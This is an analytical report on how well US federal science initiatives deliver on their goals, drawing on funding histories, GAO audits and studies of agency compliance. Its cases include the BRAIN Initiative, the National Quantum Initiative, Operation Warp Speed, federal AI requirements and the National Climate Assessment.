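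For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $3.9 billion for the NSF, and Congress eventually provided more than twice that. The appropriation was still far below the amount the 2022 law authorized, so a claim that an agency's funding was "cut" or "saved" means little unless the baseline is stated.

### The BRAIN Initiative

Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013 to develop tools that would give scientists "a dynamic picture of the brain in action". The goal is rated "not checkable" because nobody specified how complete the picture had to be or when it was due, but the initiative's funding is unusually informative.

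The BRAIN Initiative launched with a budget of about $100 million, divided among NIH, DARPA and the NSF. NIH's share became the core of the program and grew under presidents of both parties, from $150 million in fiscal 2016 to $560 million in fiscal 2021, the last budget Trump signed in his first term. That funding peaked in 2023. *Establishing a baseline*, an analysis by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, counts more than 1,500 research projects funded since the launch.

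Some of this money came from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress set out in advance how much extra NIH's brain research should receive each year through fiscal 2026. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains the later fall as the result of that schedule combined with a flat regular budget:

| Fiscal year | Cures Act | Regular NIH money | Total |
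|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $152 million | $468 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $450 million | $230 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $172 million | $230 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $91 million | $230 million | $321 million |

The important cut came in 2023, the program's best-funded year, when Congress reduced its regular appropriation by $238 million while its Cures Act funding rose by $298 million. The total still rose, so the cut did little harm at the time. In 2024, Cures Act funding fell as scheduled, Congress did not restore the regular appropriation, and the program lost 41 percent of its budget.

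Program managers protected researchers who already had grants by cancelling several new funding opportunities, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding*. *FY26 BRAIN Sign On Letter* (2025), which urged Congress to provide more money, reports that 50 percent of proposals were funded in fiscal 2024 and predicts that less than 20 percent would be funded in 2025.

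The Cures Act provided a final $195 million for the BRAIN Initiative in fiscal 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations asked for $468 million in regular appropriations for fiscal 2027, the same amount the program received from that source in 2022.

Over the whole period, the initiative received about 96 percent of the money its planners wanted. In 2014 the scientists planning NIH's part had asked for $400 million a year from fiscal 2016 through 2020 and $500 million a year for the next five, a total of $4.5 billion. Congress provided about $4.3 billion. But the money came late, rose above the plan and then dropped well below it, which is a poor way to fund research teams that take years to build. The 2025 budget alone does not reflect the program's funding over the whole period.

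### What a statute protects

Lewis's results suggest that an initiative is safer if Congress writes it into law. But he explains this by Congress's tendency to keep agencies whose work it likes, and Congress is also more likely to pass a law for such an agency. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the political support that produced the law. Lewis controlled for divided government when the agency began, but had no direct measure of the agency's political support.

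The science cases fit this reading. Constellation was canceled despite two authorization laws, and Congress appropriated less than the COMPETES and CHIPS laws authorized. Members of Congress can authorize a sum without taking money from anything else, so a large majority for an authorization is weak evidence that the same members will fund it later, when it has to compete with everything else in an appropriations bill.

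Laws that required an agency to build or keep a particular thing did better. NASA's rocket and capsule have survived two presidents' attempts to cut them back, though the jobs they support surely helped. The Cures Act also worked as written, because Congress had identified savings to offset the extra money and exempted it from the usual spending limits. Congress also followed the Act's schedule when the authorized amount fell. The full-year stopgap law for fiscal 2025 reduced the NIH account to the authorized level, which took a combined $280 million from precision medicine and brain research (Congressional Research Service 2026).

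A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a law that only authorizes a sum, and more to one that provides the money or names a specific thing to be built. A law that does either makes the work more likely to continue, but does much less to make it finish on time.

### Whether steady money leads to delivery

The next president is a smaller threat than the studies of agencies imply. Here is what happened to the seven initiatives:

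| Initiative | While the launching president was in office | Afterward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider | Approved | Funded under Bush, cancelled by Congress in 1993 | Not met |
| Space Exploration Initiative | Almost no money | Dropped | Not met |
| Constellation | Less than the plan needed | Cancelled, with parts kept | Not met |
| American Competitiveness Initiative | Less than planned | Slow growth | Not met |
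| BRAIN Initiative | Growth | More growth, then a fall | Not checkable |
| Artemis | Landers underfunded | Kept | Not met so far |
| CHIPS and Science Act, science part | Less than authorized | Roughly flat | Not yet due |

Of the seven well-known cases, only Constellation lost its funding because the next president set out to cancel it. In five, Congress was already providing less than the plan required before the president who launched the program left office. The first one or two appropriations are therefore a better warning than the next election. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, and programs that kept their funding are less likely to become well known.

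None of the initiatives that Congress severely underfunded or cancelled met its goal. Among those discussed earlier, the exascale project, the Human Genome Project and the weapons laboratories' computers all had years of dedicated funding and all delivered, though two were late. The war on cancer also had steady funding, but its goal can't be checked. Steady funding looks close to necessary for expensive goals, but it is not enough.

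The harder problem, as with exascale, is that Congress may keep funding programs because they already look likely to succeed. Some evidence suggests this is not a general rule. Kasdin and McCann found that the scores OMB gave federal programs in the 2000s did not seem to affect which programs ended. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that missing performance targets was not associated with a higher risk of termination. Ministers were more inclined to close agencies that earlier ministers had created.

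Those studies measure whether a program ended, so they could miss cases where Congress rewarded good programs with larger budgets. Official scores are also a crude measure of performance. The Super Collider's poor performance clearly did matter. GAO and members of Congress criticized its accounting for months before the final vote, and its rising cost was the opponents' best argument. Funding shortfalls also raised the cost, which made the next appropriation harder to win.

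The difference may be that anyone can see when a construction project is late or over budget, whereas a research grant program rarely gives Congress such a clear signal. If so, steady funding for a large machine is partly a sign that the work is going well, and a forecaster should not count the two as separate evidence. Funding for grant programs depends more on politics and budget rules. The fall in the BRAIN Initiative's Cures Act money is the clearest example, because Congress fixed the amounts in 2016 and could not have been responding to the results of 2023. However, the initiative has no goal that anyone could check, so the fall can't be used to test whether losing money hurts delivery.

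## Coordination between agencies

Steady funding is harder to arrange when an initiative needs several agencies, because different appropriations subcommittees set the budgets of the Energy Department, the NSF and the Defense Department. Suppose a goal needs new money at three agencies and each has a 70 percent chance of getting it. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all three get it is about 34 percent. But a stopgap law or a budget-cutting Congress affects all three at once, so the actual chance is probably between 34 and 70 percent.

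Agencies also have different jobs. The Navy may want a new sensor that can guide a submarine, while the NSF may care more about the physics behind it. Members of Congress judge each agency on its own mission, so an official who spends money on another agency's goal takes a risk and gets little credit. A White House council can get these officials to agree on who will do what, but each agency controls its own budget, and the council can't cancel a contract or fire anyone if an agency doesn't do its share.

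### A council, a lead agency or a joint command

Presidents and Congress have organized initiatives in three main ways:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Where the money sits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of equals | The members, by agreement | In each agency's own budget | National Quantum Initiative |
| Lead agency with partners | The lead agency | Mostly in the lead agency's budget | Exascale computing |
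| Joint command | One leadership team | In a large pool that the team can commit | Operation Warp Speed |

Programs don't always fit a standard model of coordination. The 2015 computing initiative had a council for all five objectives but a lead agency for exascale. The Human Genome Project had two agencies working as equals, and the Genesis Mission has a lead agency whose partners mostly take part voluntarily.

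### The National Quantum Initiative

Quantum information science uses the behavior of matter at the atomic scale to compute, measure and communicate. Congress and Trump created the National Quantum Initiative in December 2018 to keep the United States a leader in the field. Federal agencies spend about $1 billion a year on it, and roughly a fifth of that goes to quantum computing.

Congress assigned coordination to a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council. Officials from the Energy Department, the NSF, NIST and OSTP co-chair it. A coordination office at OSTP, with staff on loan from the agencies, handles the daily work. The subcommittee had to write a five-year strategic plan by December 2019 and another by December 2024, and send both to the president, an advisory committee and Congress.

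GAO's *Quantum Computing* (March 2026) reports that these plans did not exist. In September 2018, three months before the law, the subcommittee had issued a strategy promising that each agency would write its own plan and that the subcommittee would combine them. An OSTP official told GAO that as of August 2025 the agencies had finished neither their own plans nor the combined one.

OSTP officials argued that a later summary of public comments and five annual budget reports filled out the 2018 strategy. GAO assessed the strategy and these documents together, as they applied to quantum computing, against the six characteristics of a national strategy. They fully addressed the purpose and the problem, and partially addressed the other four. They had no performance measures or estimate of future costs, and they listed the agencies involved without explaining what each would do.

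The officials also said that regular meetings kept the agencies coordinated and made each one's role clear. They gave the auditors no record of the meetings' decisions and said that such records might not always exist. Meeting without records is still better than ceasing to meet, as the computing initiative's joint office did. Officials who know one another can avoid a lot of duplicated work without taking minutes. But staff on loan return to their agencies, and companies deciding what to build can't look up decisions that weren't written down. Some industry representatives told GAO that uncertainty made their investment decisions difficult.

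Congress also did not always fund the work it required. In 2022 it told the NSF to commission a study of the quantum workforce from the National Academies by February 2023. The NSF told GAO that it did not have enough money for all the studies Congress had required. The NSF instead paid two universities for a narrower study.

### Whether a young technology can have milestones

OSTP and other officials told GAO that national sub-goals for quantum computing were impractical because the technology was at too early a stage and its economic advantage was unclear. They preferred to let each agency set goals that suited its own mission.

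GAO replied that separate agency goals would not necessarily add up to the national ones. An OSTP official had conceded that the agencies' plans might not reflect a common understanding of the purpose of the federal work. GAO also noted that the Energy Department had already set milestones. Its 2024 roadmap sets targets of 1,000 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) with low error rates in five years and 10,000 in ten.

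OSTP's argument has some merit. Engineers are pursuing at least seven kinds of qubit, and a national target for the number of qubits could steer money toward whichever kind is easiest to multiply, even if another would work better in the end. However, a milestone can describe what the machine does and leave the design open. For example, DARPA has a program to find out whether any type of quantum computer can be worth more than it costs to run by 2033. That outcome is specific enough to check, so a testable goal for this technology is possible.

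Congress's goal of continued leadership is much harder to test. In CyberScoop's *The US wants its quantum lead to turn into factories and supply chains* (2026), Deputy Commerce Secretary Paul Dabbar calls American industry "by far the greatest leader in quantum technologies". A commission co-chaired by two senators warned the same day that China's manufacturing could erode the American advantage in research. Both may be right because nobody specified whether leadership means research, sales or factories, which makes the initiative "not checkable".

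### The new order and the stalled bills

OSTP neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to fix the strategy. Three months later, on June 22, 2026, Trump gave his science adviser 180 days to update it, in an order published in the Federal Register (2026). The updated strategy is due around December 19. Agencies then have 30 days to report how they have aligned their programs with it.

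Trump also ordered an effort to develop a quantum computer powerful enough for new scientific discoveries and to deliver at least one to an Energy Department facility. He set no delivery date and provided no money. The Energy Department must first explore what such a machine would cost and how long it would take. The clearest deadline in the order applies to a single department. The secretary of war, as the administration now calls the secretary of defense, must choose at least three quantum sensor projects, aiming to have the sensors in use by September 30, 2028.

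Congress has not renewed the 2018 law, but only its authorization of funding ended in 2023. The initiative and its coordinating bodies continue until 2029, and the president can extend them, although news reports often describe the law as expired, including Nextgov's *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments* (2026).

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a bill to renew the National Quantum Initiative on April 14, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Led by Young and Cantwell, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act Unanimously Passes* (2026). The House Science Committee advanced its own version on April 29, according to AIP's *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). The two bills differ, so both chambers would have to agree on one text. In November, CyberScoop quoted Senator Ben Ray Luján, a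 co-sponsor of the Senate bill, on his willingness to work with the administration on quantum legislation, which suggests that no law was imminent. If Congress does not finish before its term ends in early January, members will have to reintroduce the bills.

The House bill aims in part to strengthen coordination, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 8462, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act*. But Congress already required coordinated plans in 2018, and the agencies missed both deadlines without any obvious penalty. Another such requirement would probably change little unless Congress made some of the money depend on compliance.

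### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, the federal government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services to speed up the development and manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, was its chief adviser, and Gustave Perna, an Army general, ran operations. Both reported to the secretaries of the two departments.

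The Defense Department signed most of the contracts on behalf of HHS. The two departments had obligated about $13 billion by the end of 2020 (GAO, *Operation Warp Speed*, 2021) and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021 (GAO, *COVID-19*, 2021).

Officials looked for vaccines that had good early data, could enter large trials between July and November 2020, and could be manufactured in quantities of more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They chose six, using three technologies, so that one failure would not end the program. Vaccine makers normally finish one stage before paying for the next, but the government took on much of the financial risk so that companies could start large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running.

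The contracts differed according to what each company needed:

| Company | First large order (100 million doses) | When the government paid | Status in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | Authorized December 11 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Authorized December 18 |
| Janssen | $1 billion | At milestones | Authorized February 27 |
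| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | At milestones | In large trials |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | At milestones | In large trials |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | At milestones | In mid-stage trials |

Moderna would earn an extra $3 per dose if regulators authorized its COVID-19 vaccine by January 31, 2021, which they did. The government could end a contract if the vaccine failed. It needed that protection because AstraZeneca's and Sanofi's vaccines never received American authorization.

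The partnership could also remove obstacles that were outside any single company's control. By December 2020 officials had used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government have its orders filled first, on 18 supply contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and officials asked for 16 military staff to do quality control at two plants until the owners could hire people.

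### What Warp Speed delivered

In 2020 officials often gave the target as 300 million doses by January 2021. GAO cites an easier target from the HHS website, under which only the first of the 300 million doses had to be available by then. The first Americans outside a trial received a vaccine on December 14, 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. The first two vaccines in use had shown about 95 percent efficacy in trials.

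By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, or 21 percent of the 300 million goal. By March 29 they had released 226 million and were averaging 24 million a week, according to GAO. At that rate the total would have passed 300 million in the second half of April, about three months late. Operation Warp Speed therefore scores "met late" on the stricter version of its goal and "met on time" on the easier version, which set no date for the full 300 million. The Biden administration dropped the name on January 20 but kept the partnership and most of its structure.

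The worst problems came after the partnership handed off the doses. State and local officials and health care providers told GAO they often did not know how many doses they would get or when. The government sent vaccine to 64 state, territorial and city programs, and its planning exercises left out some of the local health departments that had to give the shots. In January 2021 the HHS secretary widened the recommended priority group at a press conference, before more doses were available, which left some local departments unsure whom to vaccinate. GAO had recommended in September 2020 that HHS set a date for completing and sharing a national distribution plan.

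The budget reflected the same priorities. Before vaccinations began, HHS had made about $340 million available to help the 64 programs prepare, compared with about $13 billion for the vaccine effort. It scheduled $140 million of the preparation money for December 15, the day after the first shots. The partnership's control over contracts and factories did not extend to county clinics.

### Does concentrated authority produce success?

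Warp Speed is often cited as an example of why an ambitious program needs a small group with the power to decide. In an article on successful moonshots, Mohsin argues that organizational structure is often the deciding factor, and that concentrated authority with a defined endpoint is "strongly associated" with the willingness to take risks that such work requires. Mohsin cites DARPA and the Human Genome Project as examples.

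Two examples leave open whether concentrating authority works better than spreading it out. DARPA ran the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which did not meet its goal. The Human Genome Project had two agencies and many university centers. Its first director resigned in 1992, and a successor took over nearly a year later with a revised five-year plan. Mohsin credits the project's survival partly to the many institutions with a stake in it, which supports spreading authority out.

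Among the programs described so far, eight had a checkable goal and one agency clearly in charge. Three delivered: Apollo, the weapons laboratories' computers and the exascale machines. Five have not: Strategic Computing, the Super Collider, the Space Exploration Initiative, Constellation and, so far, Artemis. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so the ratio means little, but the five show that putting one agency in charge is not enough.

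Comparing Warp Speed with the quantum initiative is no fairer a test, because almost everything else differed too:

- Urgency: about 449,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by early February 2021, so Congress and the public would accept expensive failures. Nobody dies if a quantum computer is a year late.
- Money: Warp Speed committed more in an average month of 2020 than all federal agencies spend on quantum research in a year.
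- Readiness: no licensed vaccine had used the messenger RNA method behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, but DARPA had given Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to work on it in 2013. By contrast, many experimental quantum computers have about 100 qubits or fewer, and GAO reports that a machine able to simulate important chemical reactions will probably need more than 100,000.

Pfizer's vaccine also counts against the claim. The company took no federal money to develop it, and its contract gave officials no right to station staff in its factories. The vaccine was still the first to be authorized, and it made up just over half of the doses distributed from February 28 to March 27, 2021. The government's main role was promising to buy 100 million doses if the vaccine worked, which an ordinary lead agency with enough money could have done.

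The case for a joint command is stronger for the other companies. Someone had to decide quickly which factories to expand and whose orders came first, and a council whose members could each veto a decision would probably have been slower. However, officials reported that the priority orders were beginning to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. That may be acceptable during a pandemic, but few people would accept it for a project to build a faster computer.

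The Materials Genome Initiative, the quantum initiative and the four less successful objectives of the computing initiative all relied on councils, and none of their goals can be checked. One reason may be that every council member has to accept the wording, as with the 2020 computing plan. Vague goals could also lead presidents to set up councils, since a president who wants "leadership" has to involve every agency, whereas a specific goal such as a Moon landing has an obvious agency to carry it out. If so, a forecaster who has already allowed for the vague goal has no further reason to doubt an initiative because it has a council.

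### What the studies of collaboration measure

GAO lists eight leading practices for collaboration between agencies, including agreeing on common outcomes, clarifying roles and putting agreements in writing. It drew them from research, expert opinion and its own earlier work. As with the six characteristics, GAO did not check whether initiatives that followed the practices met their goals more often.

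The quantum audit has the same limitation. GAO states that the six characteristics help agencies achieve a strategy's goals, but gives no figures on results. It is more cautious about its own recommendation, saying a better strategy "could" bring faster progress and more efficient spending. The audit provides strong evidence about whether the agencies wrote the plans Congress required, but only weak evidence about whether missing plans slowed the science.

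Some research on collaboration measures results, but for scientists rather than agencies. Mohsin cites Dashun Wang's finding that papers by interdisciplinary teams receive more citations. Citations don't measure whether an initiative met its goals, and researchers in one building don't have to get money from several congressional subcommittees, as agencies working together may.

A better test would take a few dozen initiatives, record who was in charge and how many agencies needed new money at launch, and compare outcomes among initiatives with the same kind of goal. Until someone does this, forecasters should adjust their estimates only slightly based on who is in charge. The number of agencies that need new money is probably a better guide, because it is often known at launch and each additional budget gives Congress another chance to refuse funding.

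## Deadlines and progress reports

A president who sets a ten-year goal usually also sets short deadlines, such as a plan within 90 days and a report every year. These give a forecaster the first evidence of how an initiative is going. How useful that evidence is depends on how often agencies meet such deadlines and whether those that do are more likely to reach the larger goal.

Completing a task, publishing proof of it, and reporting every year afterward are separate steps, and an agency may do some but not others. For example, if the president ordered an imaginary Battery Mission to choose a test site within 90 days and publish battery costs annually, the department might choose a site on day 80 but never announce it, so nobody outside could confirm the choice. Or it might announce the site and then stop publishing costs after two years, while the research continued. Similarly, in the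 2015 computing initiative, the Energy Department built its exascale machine, although OSTP knew of none of the annual reports Obama had ordered from the council.

### How agencies respond to executive orders

*Executive orders are not always effective* (Kennedy, 2014) summarizes a study of executive orders and regulations from 1989 to 2011. The study counted an agency as responding to an order if it published a final rule that cited the order as part of its legal authority. The full article, *"Do This! Do That!" and Nothing Will Happen* (Kennedy, 2014), covers ten agencies.

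| What the president put in the order | Chance of a response |
|---|---|
| Any order, on average | Just under 2.5% |
| The agency's name | About 8.5% |
| A request for a formal rule | About 35% |
| Both | Over 67% |

The 2.5 percent figure is low partly because many orders don't call for a rule. Some only set up temporary advisory committees. Kennedy's measure also counts the Energy Department as failing to respond to Obama's computing order, because the department responded with a supercomputer rather than a regulation. The 67 percent figure is more useful. It implies that even when the president names an agency and asks it for a rule, the agency does not issue one about a third of the time.

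Kennedy also found that agencies responded less often when their heads were ideologically further from the president, and when political appointees made up more of the staff. The agency's own ideology made no significant difference.

Agencies often help write the orders they carry out. Andrew Rudalevige estimates that agencies outside the Executive Office of the President drafted 44 to 49 percent of orders almost entirely themselves, according to a Cato Institute review of his book *By Executive Order* (2021). *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) used final rules to measure how agencies responded to 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Agencies were more likely to respond when the instruction was specific and when they had the capacity to comply. Agencies with more legal independence from the president were less responsive than others to orders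 the White House wrote without them.

An agency that drafts its own instructions will tend to choose tasks it can finish, and perhaps tasks it had already planned. It is then more likely to complete them, but doing so is weaker evidence that it can do something hard.

### Counting completed AI requirements

Federal AI policy provides a better test than regulations, because several groups have checked long lists of specific tasks.

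Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, listed all 45 instructions in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders that Trump signed in 2019 and 2020. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for proof that agencies had carried out each instruction, and could verify fewer than 40 percent. One instruction required agencies that might regulate AI to produce plans for doing so, but about 88 percent of the agencies likely to be covered had not submitted a plan.

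GAO, which had access to officials and internal documents, also found poor compliance. *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) covers 23 civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

Biden's order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, set far more deadlines. The administration published several reports on its own progress, including these:

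- In January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions.
- In July, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that they had completed the 270-day actions on schedule.
- In October, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that they had completed every first-year action on time, "more than one hundred in all".

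Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) checked the early claims. They split Biden's order into 150 requirements and counted one as implemented only if they found public evidence of full completion beyond the White House's own fact sheet. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) lists 11 of the 21 requirements due within 90 days as implemented, eight as in progress and two as lacking conclusive evidence. By day 180, the researchers could confirm 49 of 69, according to the institute's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*.

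GAO then checked 13 requirements for its report *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) and rated all of them "fully implemented". The auditors accepted evidence from agencies whether or not it was public.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan's 103 items are recommendations rather than orders. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) used public evidence to assess them as of August 27, 2026.

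| Who counted | What they counted | Evidence accepted | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues | 45 requirements from 2019 and 2020 | Public | Under 40% |
| Stanford HAI, day 90 | 21 requirements of the 2023 order | Public | 52% |
| Stanford HAI, day 180 | 69 requirements of the 2023 order | Public | 71% |
| GAO | 13 requirements of the 2023 order | Agencies' documents | 100% |
| White House | Over 100 first-year actions in the 2023 order | Agencies' own reports | 100% |
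| Wilson Center | 103 recommendations from 2025 | Public | 7%, with 52% partly done |

### Why the counts differ

The Stanford and White House figures differ most in who could see the evidence. The Transportation Department reportedly set up a working group on AI, but Stanford HAI found no evidence of it outside the fact sheet. The group may well have existed. In other cases agencies had good reason not to publish, since a list of weak points in the power grid would help an attacker. The Stanford figures are therefore a minimum and the White House figures close to a maximum.

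People also disagree about what counts as finished. Biden gave the General Services Administration until January 2024 to issue a framework for deciding which new technologies should get priority in security approval for federal cloud services. The agency issued the final version on June 27. The White House's January claim about the 90-day actions is correct only if a draft counts as finished. In its September report, GAO counted the framework as fully implemented because its auditors were checking whether the work was done, not whether it was on time.

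The choice of tasks also matters, because GAO selected requirements with "clear deliverables", which are easier to complete and check than an instruction to promote something. Many of the Action Plan's recommendations depend on companies, utilities or foreign governments.

The rise from under 40 percent to 71 percent probably reflects a real improvement. Stanford's researchers credited Biden's order with clearer tasks, deadlines and assignments than earlier orders. Agencies also had less time to finish, three to six months under Biden's order compared with about two years or more for those studied in 2022. But the percentages aren't fully comparable, because the later ones cover only tasks that the White House had already declared complete.

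Trump revoked the order even though nearly all of its tasks had been completed. Some of its products survived, including the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives academic researchers computing power. The pilot had supported more than 150 teams by October 2024 and more than 600 by the time of the Wilson Center's assessment. Biden's broader goal of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI was too vague to check, so the completed tasks don't show whether the order was achieving it.

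### Reports due every year

Agencies do worse at reports they must repeat. Since Trump's 2020 order, most agencies have had to list their uses of AI each year. Lawrence and colleagues found that nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published a list by late 2022, including some that clearly used machine learning. GAO obtained lists from 20 agencies, and 15 of the lists had missing or inaccurate data. Two lists included projects that the agencies later decided were not AI.

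Congress wrote the requirement into law in December 2022, but not every agency complied. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published nothing for 2021 through 2024 and released its first public list in March 2026. Overall reporting has grown, however. Brookings (2026) counted more than 3,600 published AI uses at 41 agencies, five times the number in 2023. Some of that growth must come from new AI and some from better reporting, but the lists alone don't show how much comes from each.

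Agencies have been slow to act on auditors' recommendations. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about AI requirements. Agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). GAO also listed 94 current requirements with government-wide effects but did not score agencies on them.

A deadline 90 days after a launch gets attention because the White House wants good news, reporters remember the speech, and the officials who wrote the order are still in their jobs. By the fifth annual report, a different president may be in office and the staff member who collected the figures may have left. Officials usually face no penalty for missing a deadline. The overdue plans for the quantum initiative followed the same pattern, although Congress had set their deadlines by law.

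### The National Climate Assessment

The National Climate Assessment is a useful long-running case because the government has had to produce it repeatedly, under six presidents. In November 1990, George H. W. Bush signed the Global Change Research Act, which set up a joint climate research program across federal agencies. The act requires the program to send the president and Congress an assessment at least every four years. Each assessment must cover the effects of global change on areas such as farming, water, energy and health, and project major trends 25 to 100 years ahead.

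| Report | Latest date under the four-year rule | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | November 1994 | November 2000 | 6 years late |
| Court-ordered assessment | November 2004 | May 2008 | 3.5 years late |
| Second assessment | May 2012 | June 2009 | On time |
| Third | June 2013 | May 2014 | 11 months late |
| Fourth | May 2018 | November 2018 | 6 months late |
| Fifth | November 2022 | November 2023 | 1 year late |
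| Sixth | November 2027 | | Not yet due |

After the first assessment, the George W. Bush administration decided to publish 21 reports on separate topics instead of another single volume. GAO told Congress in April 2005 that the administration had missed the 2004 deadline and had no clear plan for covering all the subjects in the law. Three environmental groups, the Center for Biological Diversity, Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace, sued in November 2006.

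The government argued that it could decide when and how to publish. In August 2007 Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong, of the federal district court in northern California, ruled that Congress had given it no choice about timing. She gave the administration until the end of May 2008 to release the assessment, which was already nearly three years overdue. Officials were able to release it two days early because they drew heavily on existing reports.

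The judge could enforce the deadline because Congress had set a definite interval in a statute. Executive orders normally include a clause under which they create no rights enforceable in court, so outsiders can't sue over a missed date in an order. Even after the 2007 ruling, three of the four later editions were late, under presidents of both parties, though by no more than a year.

In April 2025 the Trump administration ended the contract that supplied much of the program's staff and dismissed nearly 400 volunteer authors who were preparing the sixth assessment. That summer the program's website, which had carried the earlier editions, went offline. *The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) reports that the administration re-formed the office about a year later under a critic of mainstream climate science. *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow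 Ahead Anyway* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) reports that some of the dismissed authors have continued the work outside the government. Their version would not satisfy the 1990 law, which requires the federal program to write the assessment.

On August 25, 2026, the administration also proposed an amendment that would weaken the fifth edition's role in federal policy, according to Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*. According to SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026), the reason was that United Nations scientists had said earlier in the year that a worst-case scenario was not plausible. Updating a report when scientists revise a scenario is reasonable, but experts in Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) object partly because they doubt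 that the proposal follows the strict federal rules for influential scientific assessments. Former program officials defend the rigor of the original process in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026).

The sixth assessment will probably be late, because the new office had only about 16 months to prepare it and most earlier editions were late even with more time. The court-ordered case suggests that the administration could still meet the deadline with a much shorter document. A legal deadline can make officials publish something, but it does little to ensure that the contents are good.

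The missing report was a poor indicator of the underlying work in the 2000s. Federal agencies were spending close to $2 billion a year on climate science while the court-ordered assessment was overdue. In 2025, the dismissals were part of a wider effort to cut climate research. A missed deadline would have had different implications in the two periods, and a forecaster would have needed to look at the budget to tell which applied.

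### Whether reporting predicts delivery

Nobody appears to have measured whether initiatives that meet their early deadlines are more likely to reach their goals. The cases so far suggest that good public reporting is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The weapons laboratories of the 1990s got their computers only slightly late, although their annual plans were sporadic and their strategic plan was out of date. Officials of the Materials Genome Initiative published plans and reviews for years, but these described activities rather than results, so nobody can tell whether new materials reach the market faster. Published cost figures let outsiders follow the Super Collider's rising cost closely and helped its opponents end it.

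Meeting an early deadline is also weak evidence of eventual success because most agencies seem to manage it when the White House is monitoring them. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40 of 100 initiatives eventually succeed, and that 90 percent of the successes and 80 percent of the failures complete their first-year tasks. Then 36 successes and 48 failures complete the tasks, so an initiative that completes them has a 43 percent chance of success. The chance falls to 25 percent for an initiative that misses them, since 4 successes and 12 failures do so. Whenever most initiatives complete their early tasks, a missed deadline should change a forecast more than a met one.

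The Wilson Center found that the Action Plan's record was strongest on tasks a department could finish by issuing a document, and weaker where success depended on construction, appropriations, cooperation between agencies, or the agreement of companies and other governments. Large initiatives depend on those things. A signed contract, a completed hire or a machine in operation is therefore much better evidence that an initiative will deliver than a plan or a task force.

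Reporting plausibly helps cause delivery, because officials who have to publish a figure must first measure it, and they may notice trouble while they can still fix it. The exascale project partly supports this, since its managers tracked cost and schedule closely. But they did so for the Energy Department's own reviews, and they could do it only because the project had measurable targets. A forecaster who has already raised a project's odds for having a clear goal should therefore raise them only a little more for good tracking.

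Officials might also stop reporting because the work is going badly, in which case a lapsed report would be a warning sign. We can't tell whether initiatives with missing reports failed more often, because most of them had goals that nobody can check, such as the other four objectives of the computing initiative. The main exception is the exascale objective, which succeeded.

On this evidence, public reporting mostly affects whether outsiders can tell what happened. That still matters for forecasts that have to be checked against public evidence. If the Battery Mission has a 40 percent chance of halving costs, and there is a 75 percent chance that someone will still be publishing comparable costs in the tenth year, the chance of a confirmed success is about 30 percent, assuming the two are independent. The data can also come from outside the government. For example, anyone could check whether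 the exascale objective was met by using the international ranking of supercomputers, which listed Frontier's speed.

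## Independent evaluations

Officials decide what goes into their own progress reports, so Congress and presidents also ask outsiders to evaluate federal initiatives. A forecaster needs to know whether these evaluations accurately record what a program delivered, and whether being evaluated makes a program more likely to deliver.

### Who evaluates

| Evaluator | Who usually asks | Strongest on | Weakest on |
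|---|---|---|---|
| GAO audit | A congressional committee | Plans, budgets and who is responsible for what | Whether the science is good |
| National Academies review | Congress or the agency under review | Technical quality and prospects | Internal records and spending |
| Presidential advisory council | The president, or a law | Problems that cross agencies | The White House's own management |
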